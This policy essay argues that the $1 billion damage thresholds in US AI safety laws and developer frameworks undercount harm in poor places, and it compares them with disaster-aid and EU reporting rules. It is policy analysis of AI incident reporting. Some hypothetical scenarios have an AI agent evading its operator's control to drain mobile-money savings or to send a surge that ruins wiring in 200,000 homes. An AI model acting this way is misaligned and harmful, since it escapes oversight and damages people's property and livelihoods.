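The criminal group Conti broke into the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry in April 2022 and demanded a ransom. The attacks spread to nearly 30 public bodies, and President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May. The tax and customs systems were offline, and estimates at the time put businesses' losses at about $30 million a day. At that rate, losses would have reached $1 billion in a little over a month. The customs system was down for longer than that, but traders went back to paper forms,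 so the early rate probably did not last.

Whatever the total loss was, little of it was property damage. The attackers encrypted data, which counts as property under California's definition, but nobody has shown that the data was worth anything close to $1 billion. The highest ransom demand was $20 million, or 2 per cent of the trigger. So an attack serious enough for a state of emergency would have fallen well short of the trigger, even if an AI model had carried it out alone.

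Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, stopped production for about five weeks after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyberattacks by their cost, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The company bore more than half of the loss, and suppliers, dealers and other local businesses bore the rest.

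Most of this was lost production too. The company reported £196 million (about $260 million) in exceptional costs from the attack in the quarter when it happened. Even if it had spent all of that restoring damaged systems and data, the total would be only about a quarter of the trigger. Neither cyberattack would meet the trigger under the American acts, so local wealth makes no difference to the result.

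Local wealth would make a difference under a trigger that counted all economic damage. The standstill at one British carmaker cost about $70 million a day, averaged over five weeks. That is more than twice the early estimate for Costa Rica, a country of 5 million people, when its customs and tax systems stopped working. A $1 billion trigger for economic damage would clearly have caught the British attack and perhaps have missed the Costa Rican one. Counting lost business would therefore introduce its own bias towards places where an hour of business is worth more. Neither attack would come close to meeting OpenAI's threshold.

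### Poor and wealthy districts in a rich country

Wealth also varies widely between neighbourhoods, which a national average such as $263,930 per head doesn't show. In January 2025, the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles destroyed about 6,800 buildings, mostly in Pacific Palisades, one of the most expensive districts in the country. The Eaton Fire, on the opposite side of the city, killed more people and destroyed about 9,400 buildings, mostly in Altadena, a middle-class suburb with a long-established Black community. Yet firms that model losses for insurers put the insured damage from the Palisades Fire at more than twice that from the Eaton Fire, or about three times as much per building destroyed.

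Each fire caused many times $1 billion in damage. Homeowners in Altadena may have had less insurance, which would make the gap in insured damage larger than the gap in total damage. But Altadena is not poor, and a comparison with a trailer park or a public housing estate would presumably show a larger gap.

The size of this bias depends on whether damage is valued at market price or repair cost, which the American acts leave open. A typical owner-occupied home is worth about $700,000 in California and about $155,000 in West Virginia, according to the Census Bureau. At market prices, $1 billion is therefore about 1,400 homes in California and 6,500 in West Virginia. But much of the difference is the price of land, which a fire doesn't destroy. Lumber and labour do not cost four or five times as much in California, so using repair costs would remove a good part of the bias within the country.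 It would remove less of the bias between countries, because builders' wages differ far more.

Damage totals also show little about who bears the loss. When an apartment block burns, renters lose their furniture, papers and home, but someone else owns the building, which makes up nearly all the recorded damage. UNISDR cites a 2018 study of American households by Junia Howell and James Elliott, which found that racial wealth gaps widened after disasters. The study tracked families' wealth in the years after the damage and did not compare damage totals between districts, so it is not direct evidence of a biased trigger. But it means that two districts with equal recorded damage may recover very differently.

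### Where the tilt stops mattering

Very large disasters pass $1 billion in damage almost anywhere. Haiti's earthquake did, although Haiti is one of the poorest countries in the Americas. The World Bank estimated that the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar caused about $11 billion of direct damage, equal to 14 per cent of the country's output. An incident that destroys a few hundred ordinary homes will fall short of $1 billion in nearly every country.

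In the cases in between, whether an incident meets the trigger depends on local wealth. On the 2018 figures, an incident that destroys a tenth of local property meets the trigger in the United States once it affects 38,000 people, but in India only once it affects 1.6 million. Any such incident that affects a number of people between those two figures would count in the United States but not in India. Most cities have populations in that range, and most regional power companies and banks have that many customers.

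Better protection in rich places could narrow the gap if it prevented damage. An American hospital may have backups that let it recover from an attack in a day, while a hospital in Malawi may lose its records for good. But rich places also run more of their property by computer, which gives an attacker more to break.

Evidence from earthquakes suggests that protection saves lives more reliably than it saves money. New Zealand's first large earthquake of the series, in September 2010, was about as strong as Haiti's and cost several billion dollars. UNISDR reports that it affected 300,000 people but killed none, and gives much of the credit to strict building codes.

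## Whether the casualty count makes up for the tilt

Weak buildings make an earthquake deadlier in a poor country, and therefore more likely to meet a casualty trigger. At the death rates that UNISDR reported for affected areas, a disaster would need about 390,000 people in its path to kill more than 50 in a low-income country, and about 2.8 million in a high-income one. The casualty trigger is therefore about seven times easier to reach in poor countries. The dollar trigger is easier to reach in high-income countries by a similar margin, since the average recorded loss there was about nine times as large.

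Defenders of the American definitions can use these figures to give a good reply to the charge of bias. Either the dollar threshold or the casualty count can trigger the same duties, and although the dollar threshold is harder to meet in poor places, the casualty count is easier to meet there. The reply assumes that AI incidents would follow the same pattern, which seems reasonable where survival depends on solid walls and a nearby hospital.

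### The argument from "or"

The word "or" also supports the reply. Lawmakers could have combined the two kinds of harm in a single score, for instance by dividing casualties by 50 and property damage by $1 billion, then setting the threshold at a total of 1. An attack with 40 casualties would then need $200 million of damage to qualify. That is 1,000 homes in the rich city of the earlier example and 10,000 in the poor one, so local wealth would also affect whether deadly incidents qualify. The law would also set an official exchange rate between people and property, which the critics objected to in 1995.

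Because either trigger is enough on its own, 51 casualties qualify an incident in either city, and no one has to put a dollar value on a life. The drawback is that an incident can come close to both triggers and meet neither, as an attack with 49 casualties and $900 million of damage would.

The easier casualty trigger helps only the victims of incidents that kill or injure people. It does nothing for a family that loses its savings in an attack with no casualties. The two tilts can cancel out only on average across incidents, and the acts apply to each incident separately.

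### Four kinds of harm

Sorting harms by casualties and by money shows where the reply works. The examples are invented.

| | More than $1 billion of property damage | $1 billion or less |
|---|---|---|
| **More than 50 casualties** | An explosion levels a refinery and the district around it. Both triggers apply. | A nerve agent spreads through a town market. The casualty trigger applies. |
| **50 casualties or fewer** | An attack burns out the transformers and factory machinery of a rich region. The dollar trigger applies. | The same attack hits a region with a tenth of the property. Neither trigger applies. |

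Local wealth can move an incident from one column to the other. This makes no difference in the top row, where every incident qualifies, but in the bottom row the column alone determines whether an incident qualifies. The remaining unfairness is in the bottom right corner, where an incident can ruin a great many poor people without quickly killing or injuring more than 50. Incidents end up there for different reasons, as three cases show.

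Suppose an AI agent acting without human oversight empties the mobile-money accounts where 4 million people without banks keep their savings. If each person earns $1,000 a year and loses $40, about two weeks' income, the total loss is $160 million. The agent would have to empty more than 25 million of these accounts to pass $1 billion. Where people earn $60,000 a year, two weeks' income is about $2,400, so 417,000 victims would be enough.

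In the second case, an attack disables the computers that pay a poor country's cash benefits, and 3 million households each miss four payments of $15. The missed payments total $180 million, but hardly any of that may count toward the acts' dollar thresholds, because a payment that never arrived is probably not damaged property. The same would be true of a rich country's benefits, so this harm is left out more because of the acts' wording than because of local prices.

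The third case is a lost harvest. An attack shuts down irrigation in the growing season, and 500,000 small farms each lose two tonnes of grain worth $200 a tonne, for a total loss of $200 million. Grain is a partial exception to the tilt because, unlike houses, it trades at broadly similar prices in many countries. A lost tonne therefore counts about as much toward the threshold in a poor region as in a rich one, although the poor family may have meant to eat the grain.

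No one knows how common such incidents will be, but in all three cases the attack could cause no casualties on the day it happens.

### Deaths that come later

Harm on this scale would probably kill people eventually. If one in 75,000 of the mobile-money victims died because they could not buy food or medicine, the 53 deaths would meet the casualty trigger. The casualty count would then make up for the low dollar figure, provided that the law counts such deaths and someone can identify them.

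The wording of SB 53 seems to let deaths spread over six months and hundreds of villages count. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzes the bill as it stood days before the final vote. Under the definition it gives, the deaths must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model" doing something on the list. The incident is what the model did, such as the theft, so scattered deaths can still arise from one incident. The definition sets no time limit, and the model needs only to "materially contribute" to the deaths, which is a looser test than being their sole cause.

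It is less clear whether hunger counts as "serious injury". A child badly malnourished for months has been seriously harmed, but "injury" suggests a wound more than an illness. The "single incident" requirement could also be an obstacle if thieves took the money through thousands of separate scams instead of one break-in. A court might treat each scam as its own incident, with one victim and a loss of $40.

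Developers would also dispute the cause of the harm. New York's act leaves them free to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible, according to IRMI, an American publisher on insurance and risk. A developer could blame a drought, a late food shipment or a clinic without drugs, all of which are more common in poor places.

The reporting deadlines are less of an obstacle. New York's 72-hour period may not start until the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, which could be months after the attack. But someone would have to tell the developer. Members of the public can report incidents to the state offices in California and New York, so a foreign health ministry or an aid group could perhaps do so. But each office can choose whether to review reports from the public, while it must review those from developers.

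The Preparedness Framework is less likely to count slow harm. Before OpenAI monitors an area of capability most closely, the harm must be "immediately felt" or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". Hunger after a theft isn't immediate, and a government could prevent it by refunding the money. Whether a refund is feasible depends on the government's budget, so the same theft might be remediable in Germany but not in Malawi. On that reading, harm in poor places would meet the criterion more easily. The criterion probably has little practical effect on cyberattacks, because OpenAI already tracks cybersecurity.

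### Deaths that nobody registers

Finding 53 extra deaths among 4 million people is hard even with perfect records. At the world's average death rate, about 15,000 of them would die in any six months, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by more than 100. An increase of 53 would be too small to detect in the total, so officials would have to identify the deaths one by one.

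In much of the world, death records are too incomplete for a casualty count to make up for the bias in dollar thresholds. The World Health Organization's *Civil registration and vital statistics* (2024) estimates that nearly 40 per cent of all deaths go unregistered. Its regional figures come from an assessment of 164 countries published in 2020.

| WHO region | Share of deaths registered |
|---|---|
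| Europe | 98% |
| Americas | 91% |
| Western Pacific | 82% |
| South-East Asia | 61% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 55% |
| Africa | 10% |

The share of deaths registered in Africa is uncertain. UHC2030's *Towards improved civil registration and vital statistics systems during public health emergencies* puts it at one in three. Our World in Data's *Share of deaths that are registered* (2025) quotes the researcher Ariel Karlinsky's warning that even recent estimates are "outdated or contradictory" for many countries. By either figure, most deaths in the region are not officially recorded.

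Averages for such large regions also hide some very low figures. In the Pacific, only 19.8 per cent of deaths are officially recorded, according to a United Nations estimate in the Pacific Community's *Four in five Pacific deaths still go unregistered* (2026). Most Pacific island states belong to WHO's Western Pacific region, where China's large population mostly determines the average.

Registering a death also does little to link it to an attack unless someone records the cause. Only 8 per cent of reported deaths in low-income countries have a documented cause, according to WHO. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 61 million people died worldwide in 2023. Countries reported a cause for about 21 million of these deaths, and the cause was specific enough to be meaningful for only about 12 million. In most African countries, about 70 per cent of deaths occur in the community,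 according to WHO Africa, so there may be no doctor to certify them.

Two methods partly fill these gaps, but neither suits a threshold of 50. In a verbal autopsy, an interviewer asks relatives a standard set of questions about the illness. The answers can produce statistics on causes of death for a population, but they would rarely prove that one woman died because her account was empty. Statisticians can also estimate excess deaths, the number above what past trends predict. For the COVID-19 pandemic, they estimated 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million deaths in official reports. But the pandemic raised deaths worldwide by 17.9 per cent in its worst year, whereas 53 deaths among 15,000 is a rise of about 0.4 per cent.

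Death registration matters much less when people die suddenly. If an explosion kills 60 people in a market, rescue workers and journalists will count the bodies whether or not the families receive death certificates. The casualty trigger therefore comes close to treating everyone equally when harm is violent. It does much worse when people die slowly, as they usually do when the cause is a loss of money or food. Many of the countries that register the fewest deaths are also among the poorest, so both the casualty count and the dollar count can miss the same victims.

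### Looking ahead and looking back

These problems of proof arise when someone asks whether a past incident met the threshold. A risk assessment doesn't require death certificates or repair bills, and one scenario in a rich country is enough to bring a model within the definition. Many of the resulting safeguards also protect poor countries. If a developer trains its model to refuse to break into banks, that should help banks everywhere.

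A late change to the California bill made the victims' location matter more for reports of past harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers narrowed certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Requiring harm means that someone has to notice and document it, which is easier in some countries than in others, whereas a rule that depends only on what a model did works the same way everywhere.

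Most of the developers' duties concern future risk, so the remaining bias is smaller than the gap in property alone would suggest, although developers decide which dangers to study.

### Whose losses appear in developers' scenarios

Developers usually start with the worst outcomes they can imagine and work backwards to the capabilities a model would need. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, gives destructive attacks on critical infrastructure and costly data breaches as typical starting points in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It recommends writing scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the technique and the "estimated impact".

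That last item can bring local prices back in. If a developer ranks scenarios by their cost in dollars, an attack on a rich country's power grid will nearly always rank above the same attack on a poor country's grid. The Forum's two historical examples are mixed evidence of such a habit. The Morris Worm of 1988 mostly hit computers in the United States. NotPetya began in 2017 in Ukraine, which was not a rich country, but much of the damage that made it famous fell on multinational companies.

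The published definitions of dangerous capabilities describe skills and targets, and contain little about places. The risk tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* name no country, though OpenAI may take into account the views of the US government, the European Commission and "other government agencies". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths to "severe harm" and the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them, and its description of the risk areas mentions no particular country either. Brookings gives power grids and financial systems, which every country has, as examples of what California's law is concerned with.

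None of this is evidence either way on whether developers consider losses in poor countries, and the public has few ways to check. In California, developers send the state confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and they may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. New York also exempts its summaries from public records requests.

The focus on well-defended targets is a clearer source of bias. The Frontier Model Forum reports that several frameworks set their cyber thresholds by whether a model can defeat up-to-date security. Meta's first threshold, for example, is an automated break-in at a large, fully patched corporate network that follows best practice. A weaker model might fall below that threshold but still be able to break into a ministry running ten-year-old software and disable a benefits system. If public bodies in poor countries tend to have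 weaker security, which seems likely, they would be exposed to such attacks first.

Developers set the bar there because criminals can already break into badly defended systems without advanced AI, so a new model adds less to the risk. OpenAI requires that a harm be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021. But it also counts a harm as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale or at a lower cost. Attacking 500 weak systems at once could meet that test even if attacking one would not. OpenAI may change these criteria in the framework rewrite that Constantin reported.

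Meta's third cyber threshold fits the harms in the bottom right corner best. It covers "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" through large-scale fraud and scams. As worded in the Forum's report, the threshold sets no minimum sum and does not require a single incident. Meta could therefore judge how widespread the damage is by the number of victims, but it could just as naturally use dollars. The Forum also leaves open how developers should treat a model that helps many novices do a little damage each, compared with one that helps a single attacker do a great deal.

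Past incidents also influence which scenarios developers choose. Google considers the "historical incidence and severity of related events" when it decides whether the remaining risk from misuse is acceptable, and OpenAI draws on investigations of critical safety incidents. From 2027, California's emergency office must send lawmakers a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If incidents in poor countries seldom qualify for a report, few will appear in that summary, and developers and lawmakers may conclude that such incidents are rare.

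Developers have other ways to learn about incidents. OpenAI's internal plan for AI safety incidents covers more than the law requires the company to report, and OpenAI may hear of an incident from users, regulators or the press. An attack that empties 4 million phones would make the news in most countries. But the people who write the next set of scenarios might never hear of a smaller attack in a country with few reporters and no regulator in touch with the company.

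## Thresholds that do not depend on local wealth

Disaster agencies and European regulators also have to decide which losses are large enough to act on, and several use criteria other than a fixed sum of money. A hypothetical incident shows how their rules would treat rich and poor victims of the same AI failure.

An AI agent manages the electricity supply for a company with 10 million household customers around the world. The agent evades the company's control and sends a surge of current through 200,000 homes, which ruins their wiring and appliances but injures nobody. The surge hits one of three regions, each with 3 million people: part of a rich country, the whole of a poor small country, or a poor district of a large country.

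| | Rich country | Poor small country | Poor district of a large country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person in the region | $60,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| National population | 10 million | 3 million | 200 million |
| National output | $600 billion | $6 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Damage per home | $6,000 | $600 | $600 |
| Total damage | $1.2 billion | $120 million | $120 million |

The small country and the district differ only in where the national border runs, so if a rule gives them different results, the difference comes from the size of the country and not from the harm.

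The next table compares the dollar trigger in the American acts with rules from five other sources. The EU Solidarity Fund helps governments pay for repairs after disasters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advises the US president on requests for disaster aid. EM-DAT, a Belgian disaster database, is the source of UNISDR's figures. The last two sources are the EU rules on which cyber incidents technology companies must report and the EU AI Act, which defines a "serious incident". The table compares only the thresholds, without applying each rule's limits on place and type of event.

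| Threshold | Rich country | Poor small country | Poor district of a large country |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of property damage (American AI acts) | Yes | No | No |
| 0.6% of national income, or about €4 billion if that is lower (Solidarity Fund) | No | Yes | No |
| 1.5% of regional output (Solidarity Fund) | No | Yes | Yes |
| $1.89 per resident of the country (FEMA's figure for states) | Yes | Yes | No |
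| $4.72 per resident of the region (FEMA's figure for counties) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| €500,000 lost by the company, or 5% of its turnover if that is lower (EU cyber rules) | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| 1 million of the company's users, or 5% of them if that is fewer (EU cyber rules) | No | No | No |
| 10 deaths, 100 people affected or a declared emergency (EM-DAT) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious harm to property (EU AI Act) | Probably | Probably | Probably |

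### Shares of national and regional output

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2012/2002* (2020), which governs the Solidarity Fund, defines a natural disaster as "major" if direct damage exceeds €3 billion in 2011 prices or 0.6 per cent of the country's gross national income. The European Commission's *EU Solidarity Fund* (2024) states that the lower figure applies and lists that year's thresholds, which ranged from €35 million in Montenegro and €93 million in Malta to €3.88 billion in Germany, where 0.6 per cent of national income would have been €24 billion.

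A share of output adjusts for two things at once:

share of output = damage ÷ (income per person × population)

Dividing damage by income per person removes most of the effect of local wealth, but dividing by population makes the same damage count for less in a larger country. The surge costs the small country 2 per cent of its output and the large country 0.012 per cent, although it harms the same number of equally poor people in each.

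A recent case from the Fund shows the same effect. Wildfires in Cyprus in July 2025 killed two people, destroyed close to 900 private properties and caused about €253 million of damage, according to the European Commission's *2025 European Union Solidarity Fund Annual Report* (2026). The damage exceeded Cyprus's €170 million threshold for a major disaster, but it would have been only about a sixteenth of Spain's threshold.

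In December 2024, a cyclone caused €3.6 billion of damage in Mayotte, an island group in the Indian Ocean and France's poorest department. The cyclone completely shut down the electricity grid and the water network. Yet the damage was below the national threshold of €3.96 billion, which was the same for France as for Spain.

Mayotte qualified under a separate rule for regional disasters. It requires damage of more than 1.5 per cent of a region's output, or 1 per cent in remote territories such as Mayotte, where the threshold was €33 million. Thresholds based on regional output can also help poor areas on the mainland. In the European Commission's *Solidarity Fund* list for 2024, the threshold is €76 million for Severozapaden, in Bulgaria's poor north-west, and €538 million for the region around Sofia. However, a regional average still does not reflect the poverty of a shanty town on the edge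 of a rich city.

The surge in the rich country meets neither share threshold, so replacing the dollar trigger with either share would exclude an incident that the American acts now cover. Lawmakers could avoid this by combining a fixed sum with a share, as the Solidarity Fund does. A trigger of $1 billion or 1.5 per cent of regional output, whichever is lower, would cover the surge in all three places.

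In very small countries, though, a share of output can be a trivial sum. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, has a yearly output of roughly $60 million, so 1.5 per cent is $900,000. A developer might have to report a warehouse fire there as a catastrophe. Requiring a minimum number of victims would prevent this, but lawmakers would then have to define who counts as a victim.

Dividing the damage by income per person alone would remove the effect of national population. The damage would then be measured in years of local income, at 20,000 years in the rich country and 60,000 in each of the poor regions. This is equivalent to equity weighting with η = 1, except that lawmakers would have to agree on a number of years instead of a reference income.

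### Damage per resident

FEMA's main test divides damage by a state's population but does not adjust for income. The federal rule *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration* (eCFR, as of August 2026) gives "a figure of $1 per capita", which FEMA adjusts every year for inflation. Damage above that figure suggests that a state may need federal help with public repairs. FEMA also sets a minimum of $1 million in damage.

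For fiscal year 2025, the adjusted figures were $1.89 per state resident and $4.72 per county resident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Will Disaster-Stricken Communities Receive FEMA Aid?* (2025). The surge table applies them to damaged homes, although FEMA uses them for debris removal, emergency work and repairs to public facilities.

The county figure helps poor districts whose losses look small in a state average. FEMA says it has seen local damage of tens or even hundreds of dollars per resident in states where the statewide average was low. In the invented large country, the surge costs 60 cents per person nationally but $40 per person in the district.

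A flat threshold per resident still favours rich places, because a dollar of damage is a much smaller share of a rich person's income. All three regions pass the county test only because its threshold of $4.72 is so low. If the threshold were $100 per resident of the region, the rich region would pass with $400 and both poor regions would fail with $40.

In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA's figure did not accurately reflect a place's ability to recover without federal help. GAO suggested that a measure such as total taxable resources, the Treasury's estimate of how much a state could tax, might be more useful. FEMA (2020) acknowledged the problem and proposed a rule that would have taken those resources into account. The proposal would have raised states' figures by 2 to 149 per cent, and critics argued that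 it disadvantaged some communities. The rule in force in August 2026 still used population alone for public repairs. For aid to households, FEMA already considers taxable resources, local incomes and poverty, but without a fixed formula.

The figure's history also shows the risk of leaving a sum unadjusted for inflation, as the American AI acts do. FEMA kept the figure at $1 from 1986 until 1999, while consumer prices rose by 51 per cent. GAO examined 508 declarations from the 2004 to 2011 fiscal years and found that a quarter would not have met the threshold if FEMA had adjusted it for inflation since 1986. Inflation makes a fixed threshold easier to meet in rich and poor places alike, so the gap between them remains.

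### A company's losses and users

A threshold can also depend on the size of the company. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies when cloud providers, online marketplaces, search engines and similar businesses must report a cyber incident. One criterion is a direct financial loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower. The percentage applies only to companies with a turnover below €10 million, so it would never apply to the large developers covered by the American acts, whose revenue is far higher.

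The company counts its own loss, including legal advice, forensic work, lost revenue and compensation to customers. After a surge in 200,000 homes, those costs would probably exceed €500,000 in any of the three places. But if lawmakers raised the threshold to a level suited to catastrophes, whether the company's loss reached it would depend largely on how much compensation the victims could obtain. Poor victims may obtain very little, as in Bhopal.

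The same regulation also has a threshold based on the number of users. A cloud provider must report an incident if service is limited for more than an hour for over 5 per cent of its users in the EU, or for over 1 million of them, whichever is fewer. A customer in a poor region counts as much as one in a rich region, but the result depends on how the business is organised. The surge affects 2 per cent of the worldwide company's 10 million customers, which is below the threshold. If a local company with 600,000 customers ran the system, the same surge would affect a third of them, well above the threshold.

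Two other features of the regulation would be useful in an AI law. An incident qualifies if it is "capable of causing" the specified loss, so a company need not wait until the total loss is known. Companies must also treat smaller incidents as one if they share an apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months and together pass the financial threshold. A similar rule for AI could count thousands of scams by the same agent together, whereas the "single incident" requirement in the American acts may mean that each scam is counted separately.

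### Counts of people affected

EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* sets three criteria for including a disaster in the database, none of which involves money. A disaster qualifies if at least ten people died or went missing, at least 100 were affected, or there was an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance. A hundred people is far too few for a catastrophe, but a legislature could use the same method with a threshold of 100,000. The surge would meet that threshold in all three places.

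The hard part is defining "affected". EM-DAT's total includes people who are injured, homeless or "otherwise affected", and Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues acknowledge in *EM-DAT* that the last group is less clearly defined than the other two. The database's staff estimate the number of people from regional statistics when a source counts families or homes, and enter 2,000 when a source mentions only "thousands" of people. These conventions work well enough for research, but developers and regulators would argue over them if a legal duty depended on the count.

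Household size alone can change the result. If homes average 2.5 residents in the rich country and five in the poor regions, the surge affects 500,000 people in the rich country and 1 million in each poor region. Only the surges in the poor regions would meet a threshold of 750,000 people, while all three would rank equally by number of homes. Counting people is fairer because it reflects how many live with the damage, but it requires an estimate of household size.

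A useful definition would also need a minimum level of harm, or a brief failure of a popular website could count as a catastrophe. Under FEMA's rule for household aid, states can report disruptions of more than 72 hours to services such as hospitals and water treatment. An AI law could similarly count people who lose their homes, or who go without power, water, medical care or access to their savings for more than three days. This would include many victims of the mobile-money theft in the earlier example, which misses both existing triggers, but it might still exclude a lost harvest.

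There is a precedent for using a count of affected people alongside a money threshold. In its original form, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2012/2002* (2002) allowed exceptional aid for disasters below the normal threshold if they affected most of a region's people, with "serious and lasting repercussions on living conditions".

Counts of people may also be easier to obtain than damage estimates in poor countries, where aid workers may produce a count long before anyone adds up the losses. Delforge and colleagues report that 90 per cent of the Red Cross and Red Crescent sources in their database give figures for people affected. Reinsurers' reports are important for economic damage but contribute less to counts of people.

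### Declared emergencies

A threshold based on declared emergencies is easy to verify, and it would have included the 2022 attacks on Costa Rica. But governments declare emergencies for political as well as practical reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president may declare a disaster or refuse to, whatever FEMA recommends. About a fifth of declarations from 2005 to 2014 were for disasters that did not meet FEMA's numerical criteria.

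Disaster aid budgets can also influence declarations. In April 2025, FEMA's acting head drafted a proposal to raise the state figure to five times its existing level. At that level, 53 of 76 disasters from 2024 with published damage reports would have fallen short. If an AI law relied on declarations, a decision to spend less on aid could also reduce the number of AI incidents that developers had to report. Governments elsewhere might refuse to declare an emergency for fear of alarming investors, or declare one to attract aid. EM-DAT avoids part of this problem by treating a declaration as an alternative to its counts, so a disaster that harmed enough people still qualifies without one.

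### A definition without numbers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses neither a sum nor a count. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

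Ruined wiring in 200,000 homes would very likely be serious harm to property, whether repairs cost $1.2 billion or $120 million. In smaller cases, a regulator would have to decide what "serious" means. Without a dollar threshold, the regulator could avoid the bias towards rich places by considering the effect on the victims, but the bias would return if the regulator went by the repair bill.

The act also has geographic limits. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the EU country where the incidents occurred, so a report about harm in Malawi has no obvious recipient. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

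### The practical case for a fixed sum

No legislature or major developer appears to have proposed in 2025 or 2026 to replace a dollar threshold for AI harm with a share of economic output, an income-weighted sum or a count of people affected. The practical reasons for keeping a fixed sum vary in strength.

Developers in New York and Illinois will have 72 hours to report an incident, but the European Union Solidarity Fund works much more slowly. Governments have 12 weeks after the first damage to apply, and the European Commission then has up to six weeks to assess a complete application. Romania applied in August 2025 for help with floods that began in May, and it was still sending clarifications in March 2026. After the 2024 floods in Valencia, the Commission accepted €18.08 billion of Spain's €20.28 billion damage estimate.

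Much of that delay comes from estimating the damage, which a developer must also do under a fixed sum. Finding the threshold takes minutes because the Commission publishes one for each eligible country. The 2024 list used national incomes from 2022, so there was no need to wait for current figures. A worldwide version could also use national incomes, but thresholds based on a share of regional output would be harder to set because many poor countries publish no reliable regional output figures.

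A threshold based on the number of people affected could also work within 72 hours. Under the EU cyber rules, a company that cannot calculate how many users an incident affected must use its estimate of the maximum possible number. An online service can often make that estimate from its own records before it knows what the damage will cost. A developer whose model runs inside someone else's power network would have to ask the network operator for the number.

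Another argument is that a state legislature answers to its own residents, and voters in New York have little reason to pay officials to study regional output in Bangladesh. Those officials would also struggle to check damage claims from abroad. But the American acts already count foreign property, and reports from abroad can protect people at home. A model that escapes its operator's control in Dhaka may also be running in New York, so even a legislature that cared only about its own residents would want to know about the failure. The price of the ruined wiring is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

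The strongest argument for keeping the dollar threshold unadjusted is that simpler changes, such as lowering it to $100 million, might achieve most of what an adjustment would. The lower threshold would cover the surge in all three places and require no new statistics. It would also cover more incidents everywhere, but it would not change the ratio between rich and poor places. A fire would qualify if it destroyed 500 homes in the rich city of the first example, but in the poor city it would still have to destroy 5,000.

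A third trigger, based on the number of people affected, would address that ratio more directly. It would need no exchange rate, income figures or reference income. Because passing any one trigger would be enough, adding it would not reduce what the other two cover. People could still dispute who was affected, but a definition based on lost homes and three days without essential services would settle many of those disputes.

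Lawmakers could add the new trigger only to the duty to report incidents, where the victims' wealth matters most. They could leave the $1 billion figure in the definition of catastrophic risk, so developers' risk assessments would not have to cover every failure that leaves many people without power for three days.
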